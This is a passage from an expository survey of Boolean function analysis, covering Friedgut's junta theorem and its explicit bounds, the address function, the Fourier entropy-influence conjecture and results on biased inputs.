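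The most accurate function on these variables is the majority rule rather than the sign of $p$. For each setting of the variables in $J$, it outputs the value that $f$ takes more often over the dropped variables. Its error is at most half the Fourier weight of $f$ on sets not contained in $J$, so the two cuts may delete weight $2\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$. A limit of $d=I/\varepsilon$ is therefore enough, and the same calculation gives a list of at most $I^3\varepsilon^{-2}\,9^{I/\varepsilon}$ variables. *On the Analysis of Boolean Functions and Fourier-Entropy-Influence Conjecture* (2023) also cuts at $I/\varepsilon$ and deletes weight $2\varepsilon$. Its influence threshold is $\big(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{I}\,4^{-I/\varepsilon}\big)^{5/3}$, which comes from a different exponent in the hypercontractive step.

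### Where the proof uses each hypothesis

Two steps of the proof use the assumption that $f$ takes only the values $\pm1$. In the rounding step, it ensures that the approximation differs from $f$ by at least 1 wherever it has the wrong sign. In the earlier hypercontractive step, it ensures that the derivative $D_if$ takes only the values $-1$, 0 and 1, so the average of $|D_if|^{4/3}$ equals the average of $(D_if)^2$, which is the influence. Hypercontractivity gives a bound in terms of the first average, and this equality turns it into $\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]^{3/2}$.

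This step fails for the real-valued function $f=(x_1+\dots+x_n)/\sqrt n$, with influence defined as the average of $(D_if)^2$. Every derivative is the constant $1/\sqrt n$, so each influence is $1/n$ and the total is 1. The average of $|D_if|^{4/3}$ is $n^{-2/3}$, and raising it to the power $\tfrac32$ gives $1/n$ again, without the factor $\sqrt\tau$. No junta approximates this function either, since leaving out half of the variables leaves half of the variance unexplained.

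*Influence as soft sparsity* recovers the step for monotone functions with values between 0 and 1 by measuring influence as the average change in the output instead of the average squared change. The argument needs only an upper bound on $\Delta^{4/3}$ in terms of $\Delta$, and a change $\Delta$ between 0 and 1 satisfies $\Delta^{4/3}\leq\Delta$.

The proof relies throughout on the input bits being independent and fair. This makes the parities orthogonal, which gives Parseval's theorem and the formula $I=\sum|S|\hat f(S)^2$. If $x_2$ were always a copy of $x_1$, the parity $x_1x_2$ would be the constant 1, and the expansion of $f$ would not be unique. Influence would also lose its meaning, since flipping $x_1$ alone would produce an input that never occurs.

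The hypercontractive inequality with the factor $3^d$ also requires fair bits. Friedgut's paper contains a more general theorem for independent bits with other probabilities. But Keller and Lifshitz (2018), in *Approximation of Biased Boolean Functions of Small Total Influence by DNF's*, point out that this theorem becomes much less informative when those probabilities approach 0 or 1.

Friedgut's theorem can also be applied to functions whose inputs are not bits, if those inputs can be built from independent fair bits. *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem* (2026) applies it to monotone functions of $n$ independent random numbers between 0 and 1, by encoding each number approximately as a block of fair bits. If the bits are binary digits, then with the other numbers fixed, the output depends only on whether the remaining number exceeds some threshold, and flipping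 its $j$-th digit crosses that threshold with probability at most $2^{1-j}$. The digits of one number therefore add less than 2 to the total influence, however many there are. Applying the theorem to the digits yields a coalition whose size is exponential in the total influence and which has a large influence towards one of the two outcomes.

Friedgut's theorem assumes a bound on total influence, which is the average of $s(x)$, the number of single flips that change the output at $x$. Eldan, Kindler and colleagues (2022) show in *Isoperimetric Inequalities Made Simpler* that this assumption can be weakened to a bound on the average of $s^q$, for any fixed $q$ with $\tfrac12 < q \le 1$. The result fails at $q = \tfrac12$ because the average of $\sqrt s$ for majority on $n$ voters stays bounded as $n$ grows, yet majority is not close to any junta of fixed size. For any larger $q$, majority's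 average of $s^q$ grows like $n^{q-1/2}$.

The proof does not require the function to be monotone, symmetric or balanced. Arora and Montgomery, like Keller and Lifshitz, state the theorem only for balanced functions, but the same argument works for all Boolean functions.

### Explicit bounds on the list

For a function with total influence 1 and an error of 25%, the limit $d$ is 8, the threshold $\tau$ is about $3.6\times10^{-10}$, and the list may contain 2.8 billion variables. Total influence 2 and an error of 10% give $d=40$ and about $5\times10^{41}$ variables. Arora and Montgomery choose the simpler threshold $100^{-d}$, which allows $10^{16}$ variables in the smaller example. Kindler and Hafets use the hypercontractive bound with the power $\tfrac43$ in place of $\tfrac32$ and arrive at $8I^4\varepsilon^{-3}\,2^{6I/\varepsilon}$. (Their notes print $I^2$ where the division gives $I^4$.)

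Falik and Samorodnitsky obtain a much shorter list with a proof that needs no limit on the size of sets. They use outputs 0 and 1 and approximate $f$ by its average over the dropped variables. Let $v$ be the mean squared error of this approximation. From the log-Sobolev inequality they derive

$$I\;\geq\;2v\,\ln\frac{v}{\sum_{i\notin J}\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]^2}.$$

If every dropped variable has influence below $\tau$, the squares of these influences sum to at most $\tau I$. A large error $v$ would require a total influence greater than $I$, which is impossible. The majority rule errs on at most a fraction $2v$ of the inputs, so $v\leq\varepsilon/2$ is enough. The threshold $\tau=\frac{\varepsilon}{2I}e^{-I/\varepsilon}$ guarantees this, and the list of kept variables has at most $\frac{2I^2}{\varepsilon}e^{I/\varepsilon}$ entries.

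| Proof | Bound on the list | $I=1$, $\varepsilon=0.25$ | $I=2$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cuts, sign of $p$ | $4I^3\varepsilon^{-2}\,9^{2I/\varepsilon}$ | 2.8 billion | $5\times10^{41}$ |
| Kindler and Hafets | $8I^4\varepsilon^{-3}\,2^{6I/\varepsilon}$ | 8.6 billion | $1.7\times10^{41}$ |
| Two cuts, majority rule | $I^3\varepsilon^{-2}\,9^{I/\varepsilon}$ | 105,000 | $1\times10^{22}$ |
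| Falik and Samorodnitsky, majority rule | $2I^2\varepsilon^{-1}\,e^{I/\varepsilon}$ | 440 | $4\times10^{10}$ |

According to Falik and Samorodnitsky, the exponent in Friedgut's original proof is four times theirs.

Most of the difference between $9^{2I/\varepsilon}$ and $e^{I/\varepsilon}$ comes from slack in the two cuts. The majority rule halves the exponent. Dividing the permitted error equally between the cuts is also wasteful, because only the share for large sets affects $d$. Giving that cut nearly everything almost halves the exponent again, to $I/(2\varepsilon)$. Finally, hypercontractivity provides a whole family of bounds,

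$$\sum_{S\ni i,\;|S|\leq d}\hat f(S)^2\;\leq\;(r-1)^{-d}\,\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]^{2/r},\qquad 1<r<2.$$

The recipe above uses $r=\tfrac43$, which gives powers of 9. Kindler and Hafets take $r=\tfrac32$, which gives powers of 8, and as $r$ approaches 2 the base falls towards $e^2\approx7.4$. Together, the three changes bring the exponential close to $(e^2)^{I/(2\varepsilon)}=e^{I/\varepsilon}$. This agrees with a remark by Kelman and colleagues that the log-Sobolev inequality is a limiting case of hypercontractivity.

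These numbers are worst-case upper bounds from the proofs, and a given function may need far fewer variables. A balanced function with total influence exactly 1 attains equality in the Poincaré inequality, so it is a dictator or a negated dictator and needs one variable instead of 440. For threshold functions, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a cutoff, *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) proves that $I^2$ times a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ variables are enough, although Friedgut gave other functions that need exponentially many.

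The guarantee is especially weak for functions that rarely take one of their values. The AND of seven bits is 1 on only one input in 128, so the constant 0 differs from it on just 0.8% of inputs, and an informative approximation needs a much smaller error $\varepsilon$, say a tenth of that. The total influence $I$ is only 0.109, but $I/\varepsilon$ is then 140. Even the best bound in the table allows the junta to depend on $2\times10^{62}$ variables, although the function has only seven.

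Let $f$ be 1 on a fraction $\mu$ of inputs. Keller and Lifshitz state that if the total influence of $f$ is at most $c\,\mu\log(1/\mu)$, a constant factor above the minimum, then an approximation with error $\varepsilon\mu$ needs up to $(1/\mu)^{O(c/\varepsilon)}$ variables. If the total influence is within $2\mu M$ of the minimum, $2\mu\log(1/\mu)$, they prove that an OR of at most $2^{2^{O(M/\varepsilon)}}$ ANDs achieves the same error. The number of ANDs does not depend on $\mu$, so when $f$ is rarely 1, such an OR can describe it better than a list of variables.

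### The list, the table and the polynomial

Friedgut's theorem limits how many variables matter, but a function of few variables can still need a long description. The most direct description of a function on $J$ is a table with $2^{|J|}$ rows, one for each setting of the variables. For 30 variables, that is about a billion rows. Some functions have a much shorter description, such as the parity of 30 bits, whose Fourier expansion is a single term. But for most functions of 30 bits, no description is much shorter than the table.

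The two cuts also produce the polynomial $p$, whose sign is a rule for computing the output. It has at most one term for each subset of $J$ with up to $d$ members. *Influence as soft sparsity* compares the size of this polynomial with that of the table. The logarithm of the number of terms grows like $d^2$, or $(I/\varepsilon)^2$, while the logarithm of the number of rows in the table is exponential in $I/\varepsilon$. With $I=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the polynomial over 2.8 billion variables has up to about $10^{71}$ terms of degree at most 8. The number of rows in a table over the same variables has 830 million digits.

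A shorter list of variables does not always give a shorter rule. In this example, the majority rule reduces the list to 440 variables, but it specifies the output by a table that can have more than $10^{131}$ rows. The bound on the polynomial's size is smaller, even though it covers millions of times as many variables. Whether low influence makes a function simple therefore depends on whether one wants to know which variables matter or how they determine the output.

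The limit on the number of terms gives a lower bound on the largest Fourier coefficient. *On the Analysis of Boolean Functions and Fourier-Entropy-Influence Conjecture* uses $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$, so that at least half of the weight remains after the cuts. If the total influence $I$ is not too close to 0, this half is spread over at most $e^{O(I^2)}$ sets, so one of them has a coefficient of size at least $e^{-cI^2}$ for some constant $c$. A function with low total influence therefore has a noticeable correlation with at least one parity (possibly the empty one, a constant), and the lower bound on that correlation doesn't depend on $n$.

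### Finding the variables

The proof also shows which variables to keep, namely those with influence above the threshold. Anyone who can evaluate $f$ on chosen inputs can estimate a variable's influence by flipping its bit in random inputs and counting how often the output changes. For $I=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, Falik and Samorodnitsky's threshold is about 0.0023, so a variable at the threshold changes the output once in about 440 flips. At the threshold in the two-cut proof, it would do so once in 2.8 billion flips. One can also add variables in decreasing order of influence, which never makes the majority rule less accurate, and stop as soon as the rule is accurate enough. This may happen long before the threshold.

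We can estimate the influences of a monotone function from a sample of random inputs and their outputs, without flipping any variables. If the outputs are 0 and 1, the influence of $x_i$ is the average output when $x_i$ is on minus the average output when it is off. This fails without monotonicity. For example, both variables in the parity $x_1x_2$ have influence 1, but the average output is the same whether $x_1$ is on or off.

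*Influence as soft sparsity* turns the proof into a statistical procedure for estimating monotone functions with values between 0 and 1 from noisy observations. The procedure uses half of the sample to estimate the influences and select the variables whose influence is above a threshold. It uses the other half to estimate the Fourier coefficients on small sets of the selected variables, each as an average of the output times the parity. The total influence need not be known in advance, and the number of variables may be almost exponential in the number of observations $N$. If the total influence is at most $K$, the mean squared error is at most of order $K/\sqrt{\log N}$. This bound decreases slowly, since halving it requires raising $N$ to the fourth power. The paper also proves a lower bound of order $K^2/(\log N)^{3/2}$ when there are enough variables and $K$ is not too large, so no other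 method can do much better in the worst case.

The resulting list of variables is sufficient but need not be the shortest. With $I=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, an accurate approximation must include variables with influence above $2\varepsilon=0.5$ and can omit those with influence below 0.0023. Influence alone does not determine whether the approximation needs a variable between these values.

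## How short the list of variables can be

Friedgut's theorem bounds the number of variables by an exponential in $I/\varepsilon$. The address function is the standard example showing that no bound that holds for every Boolean function can avoid the exponential.

### The address function

The address function has $k$ address bits and $2^k$ data bits. The address bits form a binary number that selects one data bit, and the output is the selected bit. A data bit matters only when the address selects it, which has probability $2^{-k}$, so all the data bits together contribute 1 to the total influence. Flipping an address bit selects a different data bit, whose value differs half of the time, so each address bit has influence $\tfrac12$. Hence

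$$I=1+\frac k2.$$

Let $g$ be any function that does not depend on half of the data bits. With probability $\tfrac12$ the address selects one of these bits. The selected bit is then uniform and independent of every variable $g$ depends on, so $g$ is wrong half of the time in this case, and its overall error is at least $\tfrac14$. By the same argument, an error of at most $\varepsilon$ requires at least $(1-2\varepsilon)2^k$ data bits. Since $2^k=4^{I-1}$, the required number grows exponentially with the total influence.

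For $k=20$, the function has 20 address bits and 1,048,576 data bits, and its total influence is only 11. Approximating it with error below 25% requires more than half a million variables, and an error of 5% requires at least 943,719. On any given input, however, 21 bits determine the output: the 20 address bits and the data bit they select. The selected data bit changes with the address, so no short fixed list of variables includes every data bit that might be needed.

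A variation of the address function shows that the exponent must also grow as the permitted error shrinks. It adds a variable $x_0$ and three gate bits. The output is that of the address function if all three gate bits are on, and $x_0$ otherwise. For $k=20$ this function is balanced and has total influence 2.625. Predicting it from $x_0$ alone gives an error of 6.25%, but halving that error requires at least 524,288 data bits. With $s$ gate bits and $k=2^{s+1}$, the total influence never exceeds 2.5, while an error below $\varepsilon=2^{-s}/4$ requires more than half of the $2^{1/(2\varepsilon)}$ data bits.

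The address function is not monotone, but assuming monotonicity does not shorten the list. *Influence as soft sparsity* points out that the tribes function on $n$ variables has total influence only of order $\log n$, yet a good approximation to it needs at least order $n/\log n$ variables.

### The log n barrier

Friedgut's bound $2^{CI/\varepsilon}$ is informative only when it is smaller than $n$, that is, when $I$ is below $\frac{\varepsilon}{C}\log n$. Above this threshold, the junta may include every variable, so the theorem is trivially true. The second form of the KKL theorem fails at a similar point. Kelman and colleagues describe this as a well-known barrier that mathematicians know very little about.

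For realistic numbers of variables, the theorem is useful only when total influence is low. Suppose that the constant $C$ were 1 and that there are a million variables, so $\log n$ is 19.9. For an error of 5%, the bound is then below a million only if $I<0.05\times19.9\approx1.0$. But a balanced function has total influence at least 1, by the Poincaré inequality, so the theorem doesn't shorten the list for any balanced function at this accuracy. It is also unnecessary for functions with $I\leq0.1$, because a constant already approximates them to within 5%. That leaves only unbalanced functions with total influence between 0.1 and 1.0. Falik and Samorodnitsky's explicit bound is weaker and passes a million at $I\approx0.56$. For a balanced function with total influence 3, the theorem with $C=1$ would allow $2^{60}$ variables, about $10^{18}$.

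Better constants could move the barrier but not remove it, because the address function has total influence of about $\tfrac12\log n$ and depends on nearly all of its variables. Any general result beyond the barrier must therefore assume something other than a bound on $I$ or describe a different kind of structure.

### Discounting a few very sensitive inputs

Total influence is the average over inputs of the sensitivity $s(x)$, the number of single-bit flips that change the output at $x$, and a few inputs can account for most of it. Suppose a function outputs the parity of a million bits when ten other bits are all 1, which happens on one input in 1,024, and outputs $x_0$ otherwise. Its total influence is about 978, even though it differs from $x_0$ on only one input in 2,048.

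The theorem by Eldan and colleagues covers such cases, because it averages a power of $s$ below the first. Fix $\eta>0$ and let $q$ lie between $\tfrac12+\eta$ and 1. If the average of $s^q$ is at most $A$, then $f$ is $\varepsilon$-close to a junta on at most

$$2^{C(A/\varepsilon)^{1/q}}$$

variables, where $C$ depends only on $\eta$. Friedgut's theorem is the case $q=1$. In the example with a million parity bits, the average of $s^{0.6}$ is only 4.9. For an error of 25%, the exponent, leaving out the constant, drops from about 3,900 at $q=1$ to about 140 at $q=0.6$.

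The new theorem has no such advantage for functions whose sensitivity is spread evenly. In the address function, $s$ is 1 plus the number of address bits whose flip changes the value, so it is close to $1+k/2$ on most inputs. The average of $s^q$ is therefore close to $(1+k/2)^q$, and raising it to the power $1/q$ again gives an exponent proportional to $k$. The same happens for tribes, which Eldan and colleagues use to show that their bound has the right form. A smaller $q$ also makes the bound grow faster as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

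The Fourier weights explain the role of the exponent $\tfrac12$. Eldan and colleagues show that re-drawing each input bit with a small probability $\delta$ changes the output with probability at most of order $A\delta^q$. The total Fourier weight on sets of more than $d$ variables is therefore at most of order $A/d^q$, whereas a bound on total influence gives $I/d$. For majority this weight falls like $1/\sqrt d$, which is the rate at $q=\tfrac12$. For $q>\tfrac12$ the weight falls faster. Bourgain's 2002 theorem then implies that $f$ is close to a junta, but Eldan and colleagues need a further argument to get the list as short as stated.

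### Counting Fourier terms

Another way past the barrier is to describe $f$ by a short list of Fourier terms, which together may involve any number of variables. The address function has such a description. The indicator of each address is a product of $k$ factors $(1\pm x_j)/2$, which expands into $2^k$ terms with coefficients $\pm2^{-k}$. Multiplying by the selected data bit and summing over all addresses gives $4^k$ terms of equal weight. For $k=20$ that is about $10^{12}$ terms, roughly the square of the number of variables, whereas a table of the function would have $2^{1{,}048{,}596}$ rows.

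*Influence as soft sparsity* gives an explicit list of this kind for a monotone $f$ with values between 0 and 1. Let $K$ bound the total influence, measured by the average change in the output, and let $I_2\leq K$ be the total influence measured by the average squared change. Keep the sets of at most $d$ variables in which every variable has influence at least $\delta$. The weight on all other sets is at most

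$$\frac{I_2}{4d}+\frac{K\,3^d\sqrt\delta}{12}.$$

The two terms correspond to the two cuts in Friedgut's proof. With $d$ about $K/(2\varepsilon)$ and $\delta=e^{-\gamma d}$, for a constant $\gamma>2\ln3$, the natural logarithm of the number of kept sets is at most $\gamma d^2+d\ln(eK/d)$. The number of kept sets is therefore at most exponential in the square of $K/\varepsilon$, which is far smaller than the number of rows in the junta's truth table.

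The paper's title refers to an analogy with linear regression. A linear model is sparse if few of its coefficients are non-zero. A bound on the sum of their absolute values is a softer condition, under which every coefficient may be non-zero but a few large ones approximate the whole model. Similarly, a bound on total influence is a softer condition than being a junta. For example, the average of $m$ bits depends on all $m$ and has $K=1$ for every $m$, but its variance shrinks as $m$ grows, so a constant approximates it well when $m$ is large. The analogy does not extend to the amount of data required. With $N$ observations, the best possible error in the linear model falls like $1/\sqrt N$, much faster than the $1/\sqrt{\log N}$ bound for monotone functions.

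### The Fourier entropy-influence conjecture

Friedgut's proof also leads to a list of terms that is exponential in the square of the total influence. In 1996, while studying sharp thresholds in random graphs, Friedgut and Kalai proposed a conjecture that would remove the square. It concerns the entropy of the Fourier weights,

$$H[f]=\sum_S\hat f(S)^2\log\frac1{\hat f(S)^2},$$

which measures how widely the weight is spread. If $M$ sets share it equally, the entropy is $\log M$. A parity has entropy 0, the majority of three bits has entropy 2, and the address function has entropy $2k$. The conjecture is that some absolute constant $C$ satisfies

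$$H[f]\;\leq\;C\,I[f]$$

for every Boolean function. For the address function the ratio of entropy to total influence is $4k/(k+2)$, which is always below 4.

Paraashar and Saurabh (2026), in *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations*, explain why low entropy gives a short list. If we draw a set $S$ with probability equal to its Fourier weight $\hat f(S)^2$, the average of $\log(1/\hat f(S)^2)$ is $H$. By Markov's inequality, the sets with weight below $2^{-H/\varepsilon}$ then have total weight at most $\varepsilon$. At most $2^{H/\varepsilon}$ sets remain, since each has weight at least $2^{-H/\varepsilon}$. Under the conjecture, $2^{O(I/\varepsilon)}$ Fourier terms would approximate $f$ with mean squared error $\varepsilon$. When the total influence is of order $\log n$ and the error is fixed, this number is polynomial in $n$, out of $2^n$ possible terms.

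A proof would also imply the KKL theorem and settle a conjecture of Mansour about ORs of $t$ ANDs. Such a function has total influence of order $\log t$, and Mansour conjectured that, for any fixed accuracy, a number of Fourier terms polynomial in $t$ is enough to approximate it. An algorithm by Gopalan, Kalai and Klivans could then learn these functions in polynomial time from chosen queries, even if the data only roughly fit such a formula. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for this task.

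The conjecture fails for real-valued functions. González, MacManus and Pereyra (2026), in *Further Evidence Towards the Fourier Entropy-Influence Conjecture*, give the example $(x_1+\dots+x_n)/\sqrt n$, which has total influence 1 and entropy $\log n$. Any proof must therefore use the fact that $f$ takes only two values.

### General bounds

Bourgain and Kalai were the first to get past the barrier for an interesting class of functions, those with many symmetries. An example is a graph property, such as connectedness. Its variables are the possible edges of a graph, and relabelling the vertices does not change the output. If a symmetry moves one set of variables to another, the two sets have equal Fourier coefficients. A set with many images must therefore have a tiny coefficient, because the squared coefficients sum to 1. Bourgain and Kalai showed that if every set of exactly $d$ variables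 has at least $e^{d^{1+\eta}}$ images, for some fixed $\eta>0$, then the total influence is at least a constant times $d\,\mathrm{Var}[f]$. For graph properties of constant variance, this bound grows faster than $\log n$.

Kelman and colleagues replaced the symmetry assumption with a statement about every Boolean function. Let $r=I[f]/\mathrm{Var}[f]$. They prove that some non-empty set $S$ of at most order $r$ variables satisfies

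$$|\hat f(S)|\;\geq\;2^{-C|S|\log(1+r)}\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[f]}.$$

The theorem gives an improved bound for graph properties, showing that a property of graphs on $v$ vertices with constant variance has total influence at least of order $(\log v/\log\log v)^2$. Suppose the set $S$ from the theorem has $m$ edges. These edges touch at least about $\sqrt{2m}$ vertices, so $S$ has at least about $v^{c\sqrt m}$ images for some $c>0$, unless $m$ is already very large. The images all have the same weight as $S$, so their total weight stays below 1 only if $\sqrt m\,\log(1+r)$ is at least of order $\log v$. The bound follows because $r$ is at least of order $m$.

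Kelman and colleagues also show that nearly all the weight lies on large coefficients. For every $\eta>0$ there is a $C$ such that the coefficients of size at most $2^{-Cr\log(1+r)}$ have total weight at most $\eta\,\mathrm{Var}[f]$. If $f$ has constant variance, only $2^{O(I\log I)}$ coefficients exceed this size.

| Source of the bound | Terms with most of the weight | If $I$ is of order $\log n$ |
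|---|---|---|
| Friedgut's proof | $2^{O(I^2)}$ | $n^{O(\log n)}$ |
| Kelman and colleagues | $2^{O(I\log I)}$ | $n^{O(\log\log n)}$ |
| The conjecture | $2^{O(I)}$ | $n^{O(1)}$ |

For the entropy itself, their result implies

$$H[f]\;=\;O\Big(\sum_S|S|\log(|S|+1)\,\hat f(S)^2\Big).$$

Without the logarithm, the sum would be the total influence, and the conjecture would follow. For the address function with $k=20$, the logarithm is about 3.6 because a typical set has 11 variables.

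In 2025 Xiao Han published a bound with a correction that depends on the individual influences instead of the sizes of the sets. Li and Han (2025), in *Strengthening Han's Fourier Entropy-Influence Inequality via an Information-Theoretic Proof*, improve its constants to 1, the best possible, with entropy in natural logarithms:

$$H[f]\;\leq\;I[f]+\sum_i\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]\,\ln\frac1{\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]}.$$

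Xiao Han's constants were $3+2\ln2$ for the first term and 1 for the second. In the short new proof, we draw a random set, choosing each set with probability equal to its Fourier weight. We then reveal, one variable at a time, whether each variable is in the set. Variable $i$ is in the set with probability $\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]$, so revealing this adds at most $\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]+\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]\ln(1/\mathrm{Inf}_i[f])$ to the entropy.

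For the address function with $k=20$, the bound is 31.8, close to the true entropy of 27.7 in these units. For the majority function on about 10,000 variables, the bound is 5.8 times the total influence, and this factor grows with $\log n$. Li and Han's argument works for every real-valued function with mean square 1, and the conjecture is false for some of these functions. The inequality therefore cannot prove the conjecture without a further argument that uses the fact that a Boolean function takes only two values.

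### Partial results up to November 2026

Mathematicians have proved the conjecture for many special classes. O'Donnell, Wright and Zhou, in *The Fourier Entropy–Influence Conjecture for certain classes of Boolean functions*, proved it for symmetric functions, whose output depends only on how many inputs are on, and for decision trees that read each variable at most once. Random functions satisfy it because their total influence is usually about $n/2$ and no function on $n$ bits has entropy above $n$.

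González and colleagues work by induction on the number of variables. Fixing a variable $x_m$ at $1$ and at $-1$ gives two functions $f^+$ and $f^-$. The total influence of $f$ is the average of theirs plus $\mathrm{Inf}_m[f]$. The conjecture would follow if every Boolean function had some variable with

$$H[f]-\frac{H[f^+]+H[f^-]}2\;\leq\;K\,\mathrm{Inf}_m[f],$$

for one constant $K$. González and colleagues prove the conjecture for three new classes in this way. One of them, the $\delta$-tribes, contains functions for which $f^+$ is a tribes function with disjoint tribes and $f^-$ differs from it at a single input. The choice of variable turns out to be important. If one splits these functions on the variable that defines them, no constant $K$ works for all of them in the stronger inequality that the proof uses. With a better choice, $K=38$ is enough.

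A larger class followed in October 2026. Shmalo (2026), in *Fourier Entropy of Threshold Functions and Their Compositions*, proves the conjecture for every linear threshold function, with a constant below 8.937 and no restriction on the weights. For an arbitrary Boolean combination of $m$ threshold functions, he proves

$$H[f]\leq\big(11.238+3.4\log m\big)\,I[f].$$

The proof makes all weights positive and orders the variables by weight. When the lighter variables are fixed, no setting of the heavier ones at which variable $i$ decides the outcome can be obtained from another such setting by only switching variables on. By Sperner's theorem, a family of settings with this property is a small part of the cube. A Fourier set containing the $r$-th heaviest variable therefore usually contains a sizeable fraction of the heavier ones too. There are relatively few such sets, which keeps the entropy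 low. The result is still a recent preprint. Shmalo reports that Chakraborty and his co-authors removed an earlier claim for all threshold functions from their report in a 2018 revision.

Paraashar and Saurabh bound the entropy in terms of how hard $f$ is to compute. Suppose a randomised procedure can query the parity of any subset of the input bits, and computes $f$ correctly with probability at least $\tfrac23$ on every input using at most $R$ queries. Then $H[f]=O(R)$. For the address function, 21 queries are enough. Earlier results of this type bounded the entropy only for procedures that make no errors. When errors were allowed, they bounded only the largest coefficient. A related theorem covers ORs of ANDs in which at most one AND is true at a time. Paraashar and Saurabh note that general ORs of ANDs need not have this form, so Mansour's conjecture does not follow.

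The full conjecture was still open in November 2026, even for monotone functions. A weaker statement is known for them: some Fourier coefficient is large. This holds because a monotone function's coefficient on a single variable equals that variable's influence, and KKL guarantees a variable with influence at least $2^{-KI/\mathrm{Var}}$. The web page *Fourier Entropy-Influence constant*, which records bounds on the best possible $C$, also lists the conjecture as open and gives a lower bound of 6.278. Paraashar and Saurabh cite a higher bound by Hod, whose monotone examples show that $C$ must exceed 6.45.

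## Biased and dependent inputs, from 1999 to 2026

The theorems so far mostly assume that every input bit is a fair coin toss. In many applications most bits are off. In a random graph, for example, whose variables are the possible edges, triangles already appear when only a tiny fraction of the edges are present. The usual model is the $p$-biased distribution, in which each of the $n$ variables is on with probability $p$, independently of the others. Friedgut's junta theorem covers this distribution as long as $p$ stays away from 0 and 1, but when $p$ shrinks as $n$ grows, low total influence no longer implies closeness to a junta. (From here on, inputs and outputs are 0 for off and 1 for on.)

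### An OR of rare events

Let each variable be on with probability $1/n$, and let $f$ be the OR of all $n$ variables. On average one variable is on, and $f$ equals 1 with probability $1-(1-1/n)^n$, about 63%.

For fair bits, measuring influence by flipping or by re-drawing a variable makes a difference of only a factor of 2. Here the difference is much larger. Flipping $x_i$ changes the OR whenever all the other variables are off, which has probability about 0.37, so the flip influences add up to $0.37n$. But most of these flips switch on a variable that is almost never on. Work on small $p$ therefore uses the resampling influence, the probability that re-drawing $x_i$ from its own distribution changes the output. The new value differs from the old one with probability $2p(1-p)$, and so the total is

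$$I_p[f]=2p(1-p)\sum_i\Pr\big[f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big].$$

For the OR this equals $2(1-1/n)^n$, which tends to $2/e\approx0.74$.

In *A Structure Theorem for Boolean Functions with Small Total Influences*, Hatami (2010) uses this function to show that a junta of fixed size can be a poor approximation. The constant 1 is wrong on 36.8% of inputs, and a junta that reads 10% of the variables does no better. If any of those variables is on, the output is 1. If they are all off, the rest are also all off with probability $e^{-0.9}\approx0.41$, so 1 is still the better guess. The same holds for every junta that reads less than about 31% of the variables.

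Friedgut's proof breaks down at the hypercontractive step. The biased Fourier expansion replaces $x_i$ with a function $r(x_i)$ that has mean 0 and mean square 1:

$$r(0)=-\sqrt{\frac p{1-p}},\qquad r(1)=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}p}.$$

For $p=1/10{,}000$, $r$ is about 100 with probability $1/10{,}000$ and about $-0.01$ otherwise. Its fourth moment is about 10,000, whereas a degree-1 polynomial in fair bits with mean square 1 has a fourth moment of at most 9. Low-degree polynomials in highly biased bits can therefore take very large values on a small fraction of inputs.

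The OR is still a simple function, because whenever it outputs 1, a single variable equal to 1 is enough to guarantee that output. Since 1999, mathematicians have looked for a replacement for juntas that captures this kind of simplicity.

### Thresholds and Bourgain's theorem of 1999

Much of the interest in small $p$ comes from the study of thresholds. Let $\mu_p[f]$ be the probability that $f$ equals 1. If $f$ is increasing (another word for monotone), then a formula of Margulis and Russo states that

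$$2p(1-p)\,\frac{d\mu_p[f]}{dp}=I_p[f].$$

A function with bounded total influence therefore has a coarse threshold, meaning that $p$ must grow by a constant factor for the function to go from probably 0 to probably 1. For the OR, raising $\mu_p$ from 10% to 90% requires a 22-fold increase in $p$.

Containing a triangle is a similar property. When $p$ is such that a large random graph has one triangle on average, the graph contains at least one with probability about 63%, and the total influence is $6/e\approx2.2$. The triangle may be anywhere, so no small fixed set of edges determines whether the graph contains one, but when it does, three edges are enough to prove it.

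In *Sharp Thresholds of Graph Properties, and the k-SAT Problem* (1999), Friedgut characterised the increasing graph properties with bounded total influence. As Hatami summarises the result, small minimal elements essentially generate such a property. This means that, up to a small error, a graph has the property exactly when it contains one of a collection of small subgraphs. The proof relies on the symmetry of graph properties, but Friedgut conjectured that the theorem holds for all increasing functions.

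Bourgain's sharp-threshold theorem, in an appendix to the same paper, does without symmetry but has a weaker conclusion. Let $f$ be increasing with $\mu_p[f]=\alpha>0$, and let $p$ be small enough in terms of the total influence. Then there is a set $S$ of at most $C(\alpha)\,I_p[f]$ variables such that

$$\mathbb E\big[f\,\big|\,\text{all variables in }S\text{ are on}\big]\;\geq\;\alpha+\delta(\alpha),$$

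where $C(\alpha)$ and $\delta(\alpha)>0$ depend only on $\alpha$. For the OR, one variable is enough and raises the probability from 63% to 100%. In general the gain may be small, and the theorem does not provide an approximation to $f$.

Keevash, Lifshitz, Long and Minzer later strengthened Bourgain's theorem by proving a form of hypercontractivity that is useful at every $p$ for global functions, meaning functions that change little when any small set of variables is fixed. The single variable $x_1$ is not global for small $p$, because fixing it to 1 turns a function that is almost always 0 into the constant 1. By the contrapositive of Bourgain's theorem, global functions have large total influence and hence sharp thresholds. *Influences in Mixing Measures* (Koehler, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2023) mentions many other applications of global hypercontractivity in spaces where the ordinary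 inequality fails.

### Pseudo-juntas

Hatami's theorem applies to every Boolean function, increasing or not, and at every $p$. It uses a rule that selects variables based on the input, rather than a fixed list. Each set $S$ of variables has a test that depends only on the variables in $S$, and if the input passes, the rule selects all of $S$. A function is a $k$-pseudo-junta if, for some such rule, its value depends only on which variables the rule selects and on their values, and the rule selects at most $k$ variables on average.

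Every $k$-junta is also a $k$-pseudo-junta, because its rule can use a single test that every input passes. The OR at $p=1/n$ is a 1-pseudo-junta, because if the test for $\{x_i\}$ passes when $x_i$ is on, the rule reads exactly the variables that are on, and on average one variable is on.

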